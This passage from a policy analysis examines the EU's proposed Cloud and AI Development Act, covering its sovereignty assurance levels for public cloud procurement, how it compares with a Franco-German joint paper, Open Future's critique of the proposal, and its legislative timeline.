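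If the hospital in Bremen is public, the assessment would strongly affect which suppliers it could use. If Germany required level 3 for patient records, the hospital's current supplier could qualify, since it is German and uses a German-owned data centre. The supplier would also need a team of EU citizens, a plan for replacing Microsoft's software and an audit of the source code in the security-relevant parts. The audit could be the hardest requirement, because Microsoft would have to give auditors access to its code. Neither the supplier nor S3NS would qualify at level 4. If Germany left hospitals off its list, the hospital could move the records to Amazon's cloud.

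Public bodies could ignore the levels when no recognised service can do the job, when a similar tender in the previous year brought no suitable bids, or when complying would cost disproportionately more. The law firm Eubelius notes in *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* that the Commission does not define "disproportionate". In another recent proposal, the Industrial Accelerator Act, the Commission presumes that a price difference of more than 25% is too much. Copying that figure into CADA could badly weaken the act, because the extra cost of SecNumCloud services starts at about that level.

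CADA would also apply to contracts of any size, which Eubelius describes as a break with established practice in EU procurement law. For example, a town renting a booking system for its tennis courts would need a level 1 cloud service. A small provider could supply one fairly easily, since small companies' own declarations would be recognized automatically across the EU.

### Extra points for European technology

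Among eligible bids, CADA would give European technology a limited advantage. Buyers of innovative cloud services and AI systems would have to award some points for "Union added value". A bidder could earn them by using technology developed in the EU, strengthening Europe's supply chain or running the service on hardware designed or made there. In a recital, the Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, or 12.5% of the total.

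The binding text does not contain that cap. It requires only that the criterion be "ancillary and not decisive in the award of the contract", which a buyer can't guarantee. For example, an American company might score 88, with 85 of the 105 points for price and quality and 3 for added value. A French competitor with 78 and 13 would win with 91, despite scoring lower on price and quality. The American company could then argue in court that the criterion had been decisive. Eubelius makes the same basic objection, that nobody knows before a tender how close the bids will be. Negotiators could fix this by moving the cap into the binding text and deleting "not decisive".

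Buyers could add their own criteria, including some of the joint paper's indicators of economic value. They could consider whether developers and critical support staff work in the EU, because this affects how well a provider can look after the service. Using the share of a company's total value created in Europe would be riskier, because the criteria must relate to the contract itself.

### Where CADA and the joint paper differ

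| Joint paper's dimension | What CADA already covers | What the joint paper could add |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Checks of who controls the provider, conditions for foreign countries | Disclosure of foreign dependencies for level 1 services too |
| Skills and research | National strategies, support for research | Buyers with staff who understand what they buy |
| Value creation | Points for Union added value | Location of development, support and operational control |
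| Data protection | Data kept in the EU, security certificates | Compulsory privacy-enhancing technologies |
| Substitutability | A software bill of materials and a replacement plan from level 2 | Open formats and an exit plan made by the buyer |
| Infrastructure | Location of facilities, faster permits for data centres | Attention to hardware, which the levels exclude |

The joint paper could help most on substitutability. The Commission leaves most problems of switching to the existing Data Act, which makes it easier for customers to change cloud providers. The Act gives the Bremen hospital a right to leave its provider but doesn't require the hospital to plan in advance how it would do so. An amendment requiring an exit plan for important services would be short, cheap to follow and useful whoever owns the supplier.

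The compensation rule conflicts directly with CADA, which requires a service to meet every criterion for its level and all lower levels. Good engineering or a tested exit plan therefore could not make up for a foreign owner at level 4. The two governments could ask for weaker levels, but that would reopen the dispute that blocked EUCS. It would be easier to allow compensation only when comparing bids that already meet the required level, as the Commission did in its own tender.

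CADA's ownership test goes well beyond the joint paper's head-office criterion. Auditors would trace all shareholders up to the ultimate owners and look at veto rights, board seats and influence through loans or commercial contracts. If an American minority shareholder could block a Paris cloud company's strategic decisions, the company would probably fail at level 3.

Defence could also cause trouble. France and Germany left defence and national security out of the joint paper, while the Commission wants both in the risk assessments and expects the highest level for the most critical work. Governments that guard their powers in these areas may object, even if they like the criteria.

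### The argument that CADA would change little

On 3 November 2026 the think tank Open Future published *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a study by Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam. They conclude that CADA is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build an open source European alternative.

Warso and Irion object mainly to the "public order" test. Roughly 70% of public-sector activities would not meet it, so they would stay at level 1 and officials would never examine them for foreign access or disruption. Most contracts could therefore stay with American companies. Warso and Irion also fear that the assigned levels would become maximums. If a city wanted a level 3 cloud for a level 1 activity, a rejected bidder could presumably argue that the city was asking for more than the law allows. The study recommends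 letting public bodies choose higher levels for any activity.

The Commission gives its reasons for the test in the proposal. It relies on an exception in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement for restrictions that are necessary to protect public order. Extending the higher levels to services where little can go wrong, such as tennis court bookings, would make those levels much harder to defend and would raise costs. These are good reasons not to make level 3 compulsory everywhere, but weaker reasons to stop a city from choosing it after its own assessment.

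Warso and Irion also found a gap in the rules on AI. From level 2, CADA would forbid foreign companies to train AI on data "generated by using" the service. For the hospital, that would cover records of who logged in and when, but not clearly the patients' files. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the Commission's list of evidence for auditors includes contracts that protect data "processed or generated" and rule out using it to improve the provider's products. But the list is only indicative, so Warso and Irion are right to want the ban in the criteria.

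Its case on hardware is less convincing because a strict hardware test at level 4 would leave public bodies with nothing to buy. Warso and Irion are right that chips and software depend on each other, but requiring providers to disclose their main hardware suppliers and keep spare machines would be more practical.

Warso and Irion also object that the Commission would have too much power. It would approve foreign countries, settle disputes between national authorities and rewrite the criteria, so the US government could put pressure on a single institution. Warso and Irion would give the coordinating work to an independent board of national authorities, and require the Commission to consult the public and publish its reasons before approving a country.

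"Status quo" fairly describes what level 1 would do. For the remaining 30% or so of public activities, the study's conclusion depends on choices that member states have not made. If most of them chose level 3 for health and police data, American-owned cloud providers would lose those contracts unless the United States met all six conditions. Foreign companies seem to take that possibility seriously. The European Parliamentary Research Service reported in November that the stakeholders who consider CADA discriminatory are mostly from outside the EU.

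### The law in December 2026

The European Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers must both approve CADA. Each settles its own position, and their negotiators then work out a common text with the Commission in three-way talks. CNLL expected those talks to begin within weeks of June, but they are now unlikely to start before 2027.

In November, members of the European Parliament said CADA should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its companies compete globally, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). The two governments share these goals, but so does almost everyone who supports the proposal. It is not yet clear whether any amendment uses the joint paper's wording. The best evidence of the paper's influence would be an amendment that contains a phrase such as "top holding company"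 or a rule letting strengths offset weaknesses, since neither is common in EU law.

Critics can also cite the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks whether officials have properly analysed a planned law's costs and benefits. In *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*, the board gave the analysis a second negative opinion after officials resubmitted it on 30 April. The Commission published the proposal about a month later anyway. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, supports CADA's aims but wants its funding "secured rather than assumed".

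France and Germany promised to work together on the negotiations. At the Franco-German Ministerial Council on 17 July, they referred to a joint position on the EU's whole Tech Sovereignty Package, which includes CADA, but made no demands about the assurance levels. They were more specific about other laws. For example, they wanted EU governments to agree on financial market supervision by October and planned to develop a common approach to the rules for carmakers by the end of the summer.

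At the same meeting, the two governments called for strict limits on unnecessary bureaucracy in new EU laws. CADA would require annual audit reviews, risk assessments every two years, and either a new authority or new duties for an existing one in each country. The governments may have to choose between firmer checks on suppliers and less paperwork. The joint paper's compensation rule and its emphasis on risk suggest that they would accept looser checks for unimportant services.

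If the final law came out at the end of 2027, most of it would apply from about the start of 2029. A hospital that had to change clouds could then have up to another year. Until then, the levels would bind nobody, so voluntary criteria could be useful for several years.

The joint paper could still have some influence after CADA passes. The Commission would have to review the criteria for the levels at least every 18 months and could amend them unless Parliament or the Council objected. A committee of member states would vote on the methodology for the risk assessments. France and Germany could propose the joint paper's questions about skills and exit plans to that committee, without having to win a vote on the whole law.

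Besides CADA, the paper could shape a public procurement act, which EU industry ministers debated on 3 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026). CADA's levels apply to cloud services, so rules for software that an office runs on its own machines might fit better in the procurement act.

### The Forum, the parliamentarians and national rules

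Buyers will probably get more direct help from the catalogue of sovereign alternatives that the Franco-German Forum for the Future is supposed to produce than from the paper. BMDS also asked the Forum to promote digital sovereignty at EU level and help carry out the decisions of the ministerial councils. At the launch, BMDS did not set a date for the catalogue or explain how products would be chosen.

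CADA would create a public register of recognised cloud services and their levels, which would compete with the Forum's catalogue. A buyer could find a service in the catalogue because it scored well overall, then discover that it had reached only level 1 under CADA. The Forum could avoid this by showing each cloud service's CADA level once one exists and concentrating on products the register would not cover, such as office software installed on a town hall's own computers. A town hall could save weeks of searching by using the catalogue, but it would still have to run a fair tender.

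The Forum's other task is to measure what digital dependencies cost businesses, and the ministries planned the first event on it with the European Network for Technological Resilience & Sovereignty. A sound method could improve on the €264 billion estimate. Companies that CADA leaves free to choose their suppliers could also use it to see which dependencies are expensive enough to be worth ending.

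Members of the two national parliaments took up the subject five days after the ministers did. On 22 June their joint assembly adopted a resolution, the Franco-German Parliamentary Assembly's *Impulsions franco-allemandes pour le renforcement de la souveraineté numérique de l’Europe* (2026). It asks the two governments to:

- make digital sovereignty a priority of their common European policy
- develop compatible cloud services based on open standards
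- support joint projects on industrial AI and secure data spaces
- use more open source in the public sector
- remove obstacles to Franco-German digital projects

The resolution mentions neither the joint paper nor CADA. It has its own definition of digital sovereignty, as Europe's ability to shape its digital transformation independently and according to its values. This shows that the governments' definition had not yet become standard, even among French and German politicians. It isn't a rejection of that definition, because the drafters had probably finished most of the text before 17 June.

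National purchasing rules show little sign of the paper's influence either. France had a firm rule for sensitive data before the joint paper existed. Hogan Lovells traces it to a 2021 government circular and to Article 31 of a later law on digital security, the SREN Act. Together they require the state to choose services protected from foreign laws, which in practice means services with SecNumCloud certification. Prime Minister Lecornu's August order also relies on SecNumCloud, so French buyers of these services apply its ownership limits instead of the joint paper's looser criterion.

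The German federal government chose the winner of the tender for its AI platform in May, before the joint paper came out. The next large contract that either digital ministry writes from scratch will be a better test. If the ministry asks bidders to name the location of their top holding company's head office, list their dependencies outside the EU and provide a tested exit plan, the paper will have started to affect purchasing before the EU acts.
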